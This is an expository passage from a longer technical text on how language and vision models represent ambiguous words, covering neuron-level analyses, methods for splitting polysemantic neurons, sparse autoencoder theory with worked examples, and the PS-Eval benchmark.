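SemCor's texts date from the 1960s, so Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the test on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns. Shared form again outweighed shared meaning in the three models they tried. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57, which is much higher than where it ended with SemCor.

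### Neurons that ignore the sense

Ait Hou and Hwa also examined individual neurons, because average similarity doesn't show what each one does. For each word and neuron, they took the difference between the neuron's average activations for the two senses and divided it by the standard deviation within senses. They called a neuron sense-selective for the word if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if the neuron was active and the result was below 0.5. For example, a neuron that averages 0.8 on factory sentences and 0.7 on flora sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.4, scores 0.25 and counts as sense-blind for *plant*. In the four smallest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

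They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify the sense or the word from the activations of each group:

| Neurons | Accuracy for sense | Accuracy for word |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% | about 85% |
| Random | 68.9% | about 85% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% | about 85% |

Word identity is therefore spread widely across the neurons, while information about the sense is more concentrated. The gap in the middle column may be exaggerated. The researchers picked the groups by how well the neurons separated the senses, and if the probes used the same sentences, a large gap was almost guaranteed. The score of 41.9 per cent, which is below chance for a choice between two senses, may be a sign of this. In a later test on the 20 Wikipedia nouns, the sense-blind neurons of GPT-2 reached 83.6 per cent, against 89.8 for the sense-selective ones and 88.3 for all neurons. Some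 of those nouns may have had one very common sense, which would make high scores easier to reach, but the result makes it doubtful that sense-blind neurons as a group carry no information about sense.

To avoid relying on sense labels, Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for form detectors, neurons that respond consistently to one word and less to others. About 67 per cent of these in GPT-2 were sense-blind and only 0.1 per cent were sense-selective. However, this selection favours sense-blind neurons, because a neuron that distinguishes two senses of a word responds less consistently to the word. With ten sentences per sense, a neuron that did not distinguish the senses would score below 0.5 only about 70 per cent of the time, so the 67 per cent is compatible with nearly all the detectors ignoring the sense. Many neurons that don't detect any word might score similarly, though.

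### Disabling neurons and removing dimensions

Probes show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well. They did this in GPT-2 for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group:

| Disabled neurons | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences |
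|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Disabling neurons selective for one sense mainly affected sentences that used that sense, while disabling sense-blind neurons had little effect on sentences with either sense. The difference between the effects on the two senses was on average 6.6 times as large for selective neurons as for sense-blind ones. But the individual effects were small, and disabling random neurons changed the predictions for sense A more than disabling the neurons selective for it. The evidence is also weaker for larger models. Disabling selective neurons changed predictions three to five times as much as disabling the other groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

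The influence of word form was confined to a small part of the activation space. For 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation for a synonym from the average for the word, which should leave mostly the effect of form. They found the main directions along which these differences varied. Removing 20 of these directions, less than 1 per cent of the dimensions, lowered the lexical contribution ratio by 37 per cent in GPT-2 and 51 per cent in Pythia-1B. The paper's main text describes these figures as reductions in the gap between same-word pairs and synonyms, but according to its detailed results the gap shrank by 61 and 66 per cent. With 50 directions removed, the activations for synonyms became more similar than those for two senses of the same word.

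The signs in these results can't be right as printed. They show same-word similarity rising and synonym similarity falling, which would widen the gap, but the figures for the gap only work if both signs are reversed. The test is also rather favourable to the method, because differences for 62 words span at most 62 directions, so removing 50 of them eliminates most of what distinguishes those words from their synonyms. The finding that removing only 20 directions closed over half the gap is more informative.

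### A fault in the network or in the measurement

If two senses of a word activate the same neurons, the network may fail to distinguish them, or it may not yet have disambiguated the word. The network may also be working correctly, and the measure of polysemanticity may be counting the wrong thing.

The results by layer fit the second possibility best. Since a model starts with one stored vector per spelling, it has to add the sense from context. GPT-2's ratio is 0.71 for these stored vectors, 0.74 in the first layer, 0.63 in the second and 0.29 in the last. Ait Hou and Hwa take the rise in the first layer as evidence that the model adds to the effect of form rather than only carrying it over from the stored vectors. But the rise is much smaller than the later fall. Information about form also remains useful after the model has settled the sense, for instance when it has to repeat a name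 or complete a fixed phrase. Shared neurons alone therefore don't show that the network makes an error, which would require cases in which it treats a riverside as a lender.

Ait Hou and Hwa largely accept this, agreeing that sense-blind neurons probably represent a word before the model has resolved its meaning. They argue that the error is in the measurement, which should not count such neurons as evidence of superposition because they represent one word form instead of two compressed concepts.

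That argument is convincing for the two senses of a single word. When they applied standard measures to their ambiguous words, about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form. They stress that this figure applies only to such words and doesn't mean that 57 per cent of polysemantic neurons are misclassified. When they corrected the scores for form detectors in GPT-2, only about 10 per cent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic lost that label. They consider this a lower bound, but on present evidence word form explains a minority of polysemantic neurons.

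A response to word form does not rule out superposition either. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word pieces but 3,072 of these neurons in each layer. If it represents most of those forms in one layer, it has to store more features than that layer has neurons. A neuron that responds to both senses of *bank* may also respond to *violin* and *Tuesday*, and that overlap could well be due to superposition.

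The finding matters for clustering even if the network makes no mistake, because any positive ratio means that two senses of a word are, on average, more alike than two synonyms. In the earlier example, where a program merged the two senses of *bank* before joining either to *lender*, word form had length 3 and sense had length 2, so the ratio would be (9 − 4) / 13, or 0.38. This is within the range measured in the middle layers. Researchers usually cluster the output of a whole layer instead of these neurons, but Ait Hou and Hwa found the same order of similarities in the attention heads, which also contribute to that output. They report a similar problem in sparse autoencoders.

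Their methods for correcting it still need outside knowledge. The adjusted score requires sense labels, and removing dimensions requires a list of synonyms. Replacing the synonyms with words that had similar stored vectors recovered only part of the same space. The practical gains were also modest. Restricting a knowledge-editing method to sense-selective neurons raised its selectivity from 0.519 to 0.540.

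### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

Other researchers try to divide a polysemantic neuron into parts, much as Schütze divided a word into senses. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) cluster a neuron's responses by which neurons in the layer below drive them, whereas the procedure described by Gurnee and colleagues clusters a network's activations. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues assume that if a neuron responds to two unrelated things, different neurons in the layer below drive each response.

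Their method takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly. For each image, it estimates how much every neuron *i* in the layer below contributed to the activation of neuron *k*:

contribution of i = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the activation of the lower neuron, and the derivative measures how much a small change in it would affect neuron *k*. Each image has a vector of contributions, and *k*-means divides these vectors into two groups. Each group's centre represents a "virtual" neuron, and the program assigns any new image to the nearer centre.

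Dreyer and colleagues tried this on three versions of ResNet. The method separated lipstick from wild boars, the example mentioned at the start, and printed letters from orcas. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons they examined looked clearly polysemantic. They scored the groups by using CLIP, another network, to measure how similar the relevant parts of the images were. Clustering contributions gave more distinct groups than clustering activations. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the activations also reflected aeroplanes and boats elsewhere in the pictures, which had nothing to do with that neuron's response.

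Another neuron responded to dogs' ears and toy windmills. CLIP put these in separate groups, but the contributions were similar, apparently because the neuron detected triangles. Whether this neuron has one meaning or two depends on whether we go by the objects in the pictures or by what the network detects. It resembles the word *school*, whose different uses share something that a list of separate senses would hide.

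### Dividing the neuron's weights

PURE sorts a neuron's inputs into groups but leaves the neuron itself unchanged. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, replace it with several smaller units:

1. The program collects the image patches or words that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. It multiplies each incoming value by its weight to get the contributions, then clusters them with HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense groups without being told how many to look for.
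3. It creates a unit for each cluster. If an incoming connection matters clearly more to some clusters than to the others, their units share its weight. Otherwise all the units get an equal part.
4. It adds the outputs of the units together, which gives exactly the original value.

Suppose a neuron has three incoming weights, 4, 3 and 2. The first input is important for dogs, the second for violins and the third for both. The neuron is split into a dog unit with weights 4, 0 and 1 and a violin unit with weights 0, 3 and 1. If a dog sets the first and third inputs to 1 and the second to 0, the dog unit produces 5 and the violin unit 1, which add up to the original neuron's 6. The violin unit still responds weakly to the dog because the two units share the third input.

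Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on DINOv2, a network trained on images. One score measures the similarity among the images that activate a unit most strongly. Another measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's response to images in general.

| | Similarity of strongest images | Prediction from one concept | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
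| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |

They also divided each neuron's weights at random. Dubossarsky and colleagues had found that randomly assigned senses could reproduce much of the apparent benefit of several vectors per word. Random division did substantially worse than DUNE on every measure of whether a unit stood for one thing, so DUNE's improvement doesn't come only from having more units.

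The results were more mixed for two small language models. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, DUNE's units did best on a test in which a model predicted how strongly a unit would respond to new text, but some sparse autoencoders did better on three other interpretability tests. The ranking depended partly on how strong a response had to be to count, since DUNE produces many weak responses.

### Splitting the explanation

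*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to describe a neuron's different meanings. One model reads the texts that activate the neuron most and writes a broad explanation. A second breaks the explanation into single conditions, and a clustering program groups similar ones. Another model then revises the description of each group several times, based on how well the description predicts the neuron's activations.

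The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revising the descriptions improved the match between predicted and actual activations in every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. This comparison doesn't test the division into meanings, which was the same before and after revision.

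NeuronScope clusters parts of an explanation, whereas PURE and DUNE cluster the inputs or what drives the neuron. If the first draft of the explanation leaves out a meaning, the later steps have no cluster from which to recover it. The number of meanings found may also depend on how finely the second model divides the draft, much as the number of senses of *bass* depends on the dictionary.

### How splitting a neuron compares with splitting a word

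These methods share several problems with earlier work on word senses. PURE, like Schütze's program, requires the number of groups to be set in advance. In the main tests, it made two groups for every neuron, including neurons that seemed to have one meaning or three. DUNE chooses the number itself, but its settings still affect how fine the groups are.

Weaker meanings are easy to miss. PURE uses only the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly, so it can't find a feature whose images all fall outside that set. Rare senses similarly disappeared from the word graphs of Cecchini and colleagues before clustering began. DUNE reduces this risk by using up to 400,000 image patches per neuron.

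DUNE also divides each neuron separately, so units from different neurons may represent the same concept. It has no equivalent of Watset's step for linking the senses of different words. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing units that duplicate each other, although the result would no longer match the original network exactly.

The results are harder to check for neurons than for words, because neurons have no list of senses, not even an imperfect one like WordNet. Researchers have to use other networks to assess whether a group of images or texts belongs together. As the neuron for triangles shows, that assessment can differ from how the network under study groups them.

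Clustering contributions could help to distinguish a neuron that detects a word form from one that combines two concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to *bank* because a unit in the layer below detects that word. The same unit drives it in sentences about loans and rivers, so the contributions should form one cluster, and DUNE should leave the neuron whole. If separate units for finance and landscape drive the neuron, DUNE should split it. NeuronScope might report two meanings either way, because the texts look the same in both cases. None of the three studies tested contribution clustering on ambiguous words.

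## Why a sparse autoencoder might separate or blend senses

PURE and DUNE divide one neuron at a time, so they can miss a concept spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for directions that recur in the activations of a whole layer. Like the sparse coding that Arora and colleagues applied to word embeddings, it describes each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An activation for *bank* in a sentence about loans could be the sum of an entry for the word and an entry for finance. But the dictionary could also contain a single entry for *bank* that covers both its financial and river senses. The training objective doesn't refer to words or senses, so the result depends on which dictionary best reconstructs the activations from a few entries at a time.

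### Encoder, decoder and loss

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The first part of an SAE, the encoder, computes how active each latent is for a given activation x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector, and its dot product with x is large when x contains the pattern that latent *i* detects. The bias bᵢ is a number, and if it is negative, it sets a threshold that the dot product has to exceed for the latent to be active. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a latent's activation is either zero or positive.

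The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ × dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the latent's direction, and c is a constant vector added to every reconstruction. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds up the values of the active latents, and λ sets the weight of this sum. Without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct activations well by using many latents at once, but few of them would be likely to mean anything. The penalty also makes the value of each active latent slightly lower than the value that would give the best reconstruction.

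If directions could have any length, training could double a direction's length and halve the latent's value, which would lower the L1 penalty without changing the output. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) therefore gave every direction a length of 1. Another common design, the TopK SAE, has no L1 penalty and instead keeps the *k* most active latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

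Older sparse coding methods search for the best combination of latents separately for each activation. Bricken and colleagues preferred an encoder because it could process billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information that the network itself can't use.

### *K*-means as a limiting case

An SAE becomes *k*-means if we let exactly one latent be active at a time, fix its value at 1, allow directions of any length, and drop the penalty and the constant vector. The loss is then the squared distance between an activation and one dictionary entry, so the entries are cluster centres. *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) describes *k*-means as this special case of dictionary learning, and *SplInterp* (2025) extends the comparison to SAEs.

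An ordinary SAE relaxes both restrictions. A latent's value can vary, so weak and strong activations in the same direction can use the same latent. Several latents can also be active together, so an occurrence can belong to more than one group. With 1,000 centres, *k*-means can distinguish 1,000 groups, whereas an SAE with 1,000 latents, three active at a time, has about 166 million possible combinations.

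An SAE can represent a word's form, grammar and sense with separate latents, which removes a difficulty with clustering BERT's activations. *SplInterp* shows that a more general method, which divides activations into regions and fits each region with its own set of directions, would reconstruct them more accurately than an SAE, but without a shared dictionary of latents to interpret.

### Senses in BERT and contexts in a small model

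In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues used sparse coding on BERT two years before SAEs became popular. They learned one dictionary for the activations of all 12 layers, and some of its entries each corresponded to a single sense of a word.

One entry responded to *left*. Before the first layer, its strongest examples mixed several senses, including "left hand" and "left his family". By the fourth layer, the strongest examples all used *left* in the sense of departing. Yun and colleagues then tested whether this entry alone could identify when *left* was a verb, using text with hand-labelled parts of speech. Its F1 score was 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech and 94.1 for an older program.

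The test measured grammar more than meaning, since "left hand" and "he left" differ in part of speech. Yun and colleagues also describe entries for *mind*, *park* and *light*. But one of the three examples for *light* as a source of illumination is a "light-brown" car, so that entry may cover more than one sense.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In small dictionaries, some latents responded to every occurrence of one token, such as a capital P split from the start of a word like "Pattern". In larger dictionaries, many latents responded to the same P, each in a different context.

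This process could separate the senses of *bank*, but it also separates uses of a word that don't differ in sense. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to *the* in different contexts, such as mathematical prose.

A control experiment suggests that latents for word forms are especially easy to find. Bricken and colleagues shuffled a language model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many latents still responded to single words or word pieces, such as *file* and *nature*. A latent that responds to every use of *bank* therefore needn't reflect anything the model has learned about banks.

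### A worked example

A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates when an SAE should separate two senses. Suppose *bank* has the activation w + s₁ when it means a lender and w + s₂ when it means a riverside, where w represents the word's form and s₁ and s₂ represent its senses. The vector w has length 3, s₁ and s₂ each have length 1, and all three are at right angles to one another. Each activation then has a squared length of 3² + 1² = 10.

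With one latent for both senses, and equal numbers of each, the best reconstruction is the average, w + ½s₁ + ½s₂. The squared error is 0.5, or 5 per cent of the activation's squared length. The alternatives are as follows, ignoring the slight reduction in values that the penalty causes:

| Latents used for *bank* | Number | Squared error | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word form only | 1 | 1.0 | 3.00 |
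| Blend of both senses | 1 | 0.5 | 3.08 |
| One for each sense of *bank* | 2 | 0 | 3.16 |
| One for the form and one for each sense | 3 | 0 | 4.00 |

Two sense-specific latents reconstruct the activations perfectly. Only one is active at a time, with a value of √10, or about 3.16. If form and sense have separate latents instead, two are active at once, and their values add up to 4. The penalty therefore favours the sense-specific pair.

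The encoder's bias can help a latent respond to a word only when the word has a particular sense. For example, the form *bank* and the financial sense might each add 3.16 to a latent's total, while the bias subtracts 3.16. The total is then 3.16 when *bank* means a lender. It is zero when *bank* means a riverside, and also zero for the word *lender*, which has the financial sense but not the form.

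When many words share the same topics, sense-specific latents take up more of the dictionary than separate latents for forms and topics. Suppose 100 words have two senses each, drawn from 20 topics. One blended latent per word takes 100 latents, and one latent per sense takes 200. One latent for each form and each topic takes only 120. An SAE with exactly 120 latents could learn these form and topic latents, or it could blend the senses of 80 words and separate those of the other 20. The second option leaves an average error of 0.4 but has a smaller L1 penalty, so its total loss is lower when λ is above roughly 0.5. Raising λ can therefore cause blending even in a dictionary large enough to avoid it.

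When latents are scarce, a sparse autoencoder blends rare senses first. The average error of a blended latent is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the rarer sense. This error falls from 0.5 when the two senses are equally common to 0.18 when 90 per cent of the uses concern lenders, and to 0.02 when 99 per cent do. Adding a latent for the rare sense therefore reduces the average error only slightly, even though that sense has the larger error without it. With the 90/10 split, the error is 1.62 for a riverside use and 0.02 for a lender use.

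The total saving also depends on how often the word occurs, so separating a word whose senses split 90/10 saves about as much as separating an evenly split word that occurs a third as often. Separating related senses saves less than separating unrelated ones. If the two sense parts had a cosine of 0.8 with each other, as those for the institution and building senses of *school* might, blending them evenly would leave an error of 0.1, or 1 per cent.

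The example also assumes that the activation contains the sense, which isn't so when a left-to-right model has yet to reach the informative words.

The blended latent in the table is an example of hedging, a term from *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and features tend to occur together, a latent for one feature picks up parts of others. *Feature Hedging* argues that both conditions almost certainly hold in SAEs trained on language models. In the table, the form latent includes half of each sense because this reduces the error from 1 to 0.5. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term of the loss and gets worse in smaller dictionaries.

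### Splitting and absorption

The latent for P is an example of what Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a small dictionary. Splitting is often desirable for an ambiguous word, since a single *bank* latent might become one for lenders and one for riversides. But the larger dictionary might first split the lender sense by context, with one latent for financial news and another for legal documents, while a rare sense stays blended with others.

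Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered a related problem, feature absorption, while studying how models represent spelling (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). One latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model appeared to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on *short*, although the model could spell that word. A different latent, which responded to variants of *short*, was active instead.

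Chanin and colleagues compared both latents with a probe trained to recognise the first letter. The *short* latent's cosine similarity with the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the other latent's. But it was about five times as active on *short*, so it supplied a similar amount of information that the word starts with S. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction.

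Absorption lowers the penalty whenever one feature occurs only together with another. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" each have length 1 and lie at right angles. On the word *short*, two separate latents give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent for the sum of the features gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, and the latent for S can stay inactive. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. Their proof lets directions grow longer, which reduces the penalty to 1, but absorption still lowers the penalty when the length is fixed.

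"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including TopK ones. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents. Enlarging a dictionary may therefore reduce hedging but make absorption worse.

Their experiments did not involve ambiguous words, but absorption could affect these in two ways. First, a latent for the word *bank* might respond to every use except the riverside sense, because a separate latent handles that one. A researcher who looked at its strongest examples might label it "bank, financial institution", when the accurate label would be "*bank*, unless a river is involved". The researcher could check by testing a third sense, such as a bank of switches. A latent for the financial sense should not respond, but one for the word with an exception should.

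Second, a general finance latent might respond to *lender*, *creditor* and *loan* but not to *bank*, because a latent for the financial sense of *bank* has absorbed the finance direction. *Bank* would then be missing from the finance group, much as it can be when a hard clustering method places it with rivers. The reconstruction would still contain the financial meaning of *bank*, but someone looking only at the words that activate the finance latent would miss it.

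### Larger dictionaries and meta-SAEs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no dictionary size, between the small ones that blend features and the larger ones that split them, at which each latent corresponds to exactly one feature of the network. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

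To test completeness, they compared SAEs of different sizes by adding latents from a larger one to a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. An added latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction if it contains new information. If the smaller SAE already represents that information, the reconstruction includes it twice and gets worse. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

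Some latents in the larger SAE added information. For example, the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but no latent in the SAE with 768 latents resembled it. Other latents were narrower versions of those in the smaller SAE and could replace them. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them.

Leask and colleagues explain these combinations with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two per object. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, such as "blue square", and use only one per object. This makes it sparser, but its latents are less basic. A sense-specific latent for *bank* similarly combines a word form with a sense, as "blue square" combines a shape with a colour. Such latents may suit a researcher looking for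 senses but would not suit one looking for the network's basic parts.

To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents. The first SAE had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304, and about four of them were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

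The parts also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of similar size, which supports the idea that larger dictionaries combine what smaller ones keep separate. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

A meta-SAE could help detect latents that blend the senses of an ambiguous word. It should break a blended latent for *bank* into parts for the word itself, finance and rivers, whereas a latent for the financial sense should have no river part. This test would not require labelled sentences, but it has two weaknesses.

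The sense parts may be too small to detect. In the worked example, each sense contributes 2.6 per cent of the squared length of an evenly blended direction. With a 90/10 split, the rarer sense contributes 0.1 per cent. Contributions this small could easily be lost in the variance that the meta-SAE fails to explain.

Finding that a latent has several parts doesn't show that it is ambiguous. Einstein and the atom for biochemistry in word embeddings each have several parts but only one meaning. A researcher would still have to check whether a latent for "bank" responds in sentences about both lenders and rivers.

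The stitching results are similarly hard to apply to senses. Leask and colleagues treated a GPT-2 latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. In the worked example, a latent for the riverside sense has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with a blended latent dominated by the lender sense. It would count as another version of the blended latent, even though the smaller SAE had no separate latent for the riverside sense.

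Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is close to Kilgarriff's view that a word's senses depend on one's purpose. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and noted that they had studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### Whether latents are parts of meaning

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers whether SAEs support the idea, from philosophy of language, that a word's meaning is built from simpler meanings. On this view, *king* might combine meanings such as "royal", "male" and "leader". Grindrod defends holism, the rival view that words get their meanings at least partly from their relations to other words.

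SAEs seem to support the first view, since they rebuild an activation by adding up latents that people can often interpret. But Grindrod argues that pieces aren't parts of something's meaning just because it can be rebuilt from them. Suppose someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts every sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be identical, and the person could reassemble words from them, but couldn't learn from the strips what the words mean.

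The latents are another reason for doubt. Grindrod examined the latents from Bricken and colleagues that were active for *growing* in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The most active one detected forms of the word *grow*, and another detected the ending *-ing*. The other two seemed to respond to first-person contexts and to verbs involving the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence, but most of its meaning is in a single latent that amounts to "grow".

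Grindrod also cites absorption and combinations such as "blue square" as evidence that sparsity is an imperfect guide to meaning. Grindrod concludes that latents don't currently look like basic parts of meaning, and that holists can place them in the same network of similarities as words. This conclusion doesn't rely on the argument of Leask and colleagues, which Grindrod calls somewhat preliminary because it covers "just two SAEs". In fact, Leask and colleagues used ten, although they trained their main meta-SAE on only one.

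Grindrod's argument is a reason not to treat a latent as a word sense just because its label is convincing. But a latent can be useful without being a basic part of meaning. For example, one that responds to *bank* only in sentences about lenders still separates the word's senses.

### When blending is the best solution

Researchers proposed several theories in 2026 to predict what an SAE will learn. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* states the most basic limit, that an SAE needs at least as many latents as concepts for each latent to represent a single concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* treats polysemanticity as a third quantity to weigh against the code's rate and the reconstruction's accuracy.

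In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sums of a few basic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, including a suitable limit on the number of active latents, larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common.

Their account of related features closely matches the worked example. Suppose a general feature always occurs with one of two specific features, as the word form *bank* occurs with one of two senses. A dictionary with only one latent learns a blend dominated by the general feature. With two latents, each combines the general feature with one of the specific ones. With three, the dictionary can learn a separate latent for each of the three features.

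Peng and colleagues tested the theory on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to texts about mathematical transforms, the *Transformers* franchise and electrical transformers. The largest SAE had separate latents for these topics. This resembles separating the senses of an ambiguous word, although the words are not all identical and each vector represents a whole text instead of a single occurrence of a word.

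They also found that about 70 per cent of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. This suggests that SAEs of different sizes have more in common than Leask and colleagues' work might imply. But a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, so a blended latent for *bank* could match a sense-specific one. The result is therefore better evidence that larger SAEs still have latents for the same words or topics than that those latents keep the same meanings.

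The two studies also treated sparsity differently. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 in their smallest SAEs to 128 in their largest, while the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues averaged between 35 and 44 at every size. If Peng and colleagues are right that too few active latents force features to combine, this might explain some of the combinations in the larger GPT-2 dictionaries. However, the models are too different to confirm this by comparing the numbers.

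In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studied dictionaries that minimise the error plus the L1 penalty, without requiring a particular kind of encoder, and derived a test for whether adding another latent could lower the loss. With the penalty written as above, a new latent helps if the remaining error vector for any activation is longer than λ/2.

The test implies that a blend is never the best solution in the worked example if the dictionary has room for another latent. The penalty lowers an active latent's value by λ/2, which leaves an error of that length along the latent's direction. A blend of two equally common senses adds an error of length 0.71 at right angles to that direction, so the total error is always longer than λ/2. This holds for any penalty that leaves the blended latent active, and for rare senses as well as common ones. Frequency matters only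 when the dictionary is too small to give every sense its own latent.

Dorrell's results also explain splitting and absorption. In a dictionary that minimises this loss, no latent can be active only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction. A latent for all uses of *bank* therefore can't coexist with one for riverside uses alone. Either the general latent stops being active for riverside uses, or it splits completely into narrower latents. Among 3,700 frequently active latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, Dorrell found no pair that broke the conditions on the text used for training, though some pairs did on French, German and computer code.

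With an unlimited dictionary, the L1 penalty leads to one latent for every direction in which activations lie, because a single latent pointing at an activation always incurs a smaller penalty than two that add up to it. An SAE could therefore separate the senses of *bank* at a moderate dictionary size and, at larger sizes, keep dividing each sense by context, as Bricken and colleagues saw with *the*.

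Peng and colleagues predict the opposite for very large dictionaries, where general latents should return alongside specific ones. The theories differ mainly because they assume different kinds of sparsity. A TopK SAE can activate up to a fixed number of latents, and using fewer does not reduce its loss, so training puts less pressure on it to combine a word's form with its sense.

An experiment with spelling supports this. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly all the tested words starting with *a*. With 2,048 latents, the most general one responded to all the words starting with *ah* but only 24 per cent of those starting with *ab*. With 131,072 latents, a general one again responded to at least 93 per cent of the words in each of the four groups tested, while other latents detected the two-letter beginnings. The drop in coverage disappeared when Peng and colleagues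 let the smaller SAEs have as many active latents as the largest one.

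## Tests of sparse autoencoders on ambiguous words

In theory, an SAE may separate or blend the senses of *bank*, depending on the size of its dictionary and how training enforces sparsity. Researchers usually judge SAEs by their reconstruction error and the number of latents active at once, but neither measures whether a latent mixes two senses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight broader tests, including tests of absorption and the removal of unwanted knowledge. Minegishi and colleagues designed PS-Eval specifically to test SAEs on ambiguous words.

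### The strongest latent for a word

PS-Eval is based on Word-in-Context, a collection of sentence pairs that share a word. Minegishi and colleagues kept only words that are a single token in GPT-2 Small. Half of PS-Eval's 1,112 pairs use the shared word in the same sense, and half use it in different senses. In one different-sense pair, one sentence is about astronauts walking in outer *space* and the other is about a *space* between someone's teeth.

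After each sentence they add the start of a definition, such as "The space means", and measure the activation at the repeated word. GPT-2 has processed the whole sentence by then, which avoids the problem that led Haber and Poesio to leave GPT-2 out of their analysis.

The test then compares the strongest latent for the word in the two sentences:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
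| Same strongest latent | correct | error |
| Different strongest latents | error | correct |

Accuracy is the share of pairs classified correctly, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same strongest latent, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs whose strongest latents differ. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest latent that have the same meaning. F1 combines precision and recall.

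A public SAE for GPT-2 Small reached an accuracy of 66 per cent. Its strongest latent stayed the same in 94 per cent of the same-meaning pairs, but also in 62 per cent of the different-meaning pairs. A public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a newer and larger model, reached only 52 per cent. Its strongest latent stayed the same in 74 per cent of same-meaning pairs and 70 per cent of different-meaning pairs, so it hardly depended on the word's sense. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that SAEs need tuning for each model.

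Alternatively, the Gemma SAE may represent the senses, but not in its strongest latent. In the earlier worked example, a dictionary with one latent for the form *bank* and one for each sense distinguished the senses. But the form latent was always the strongest, so PS-Eval would count every different-meaning pair as an error, while it would pass a dictionary with one combined latent for each sense.

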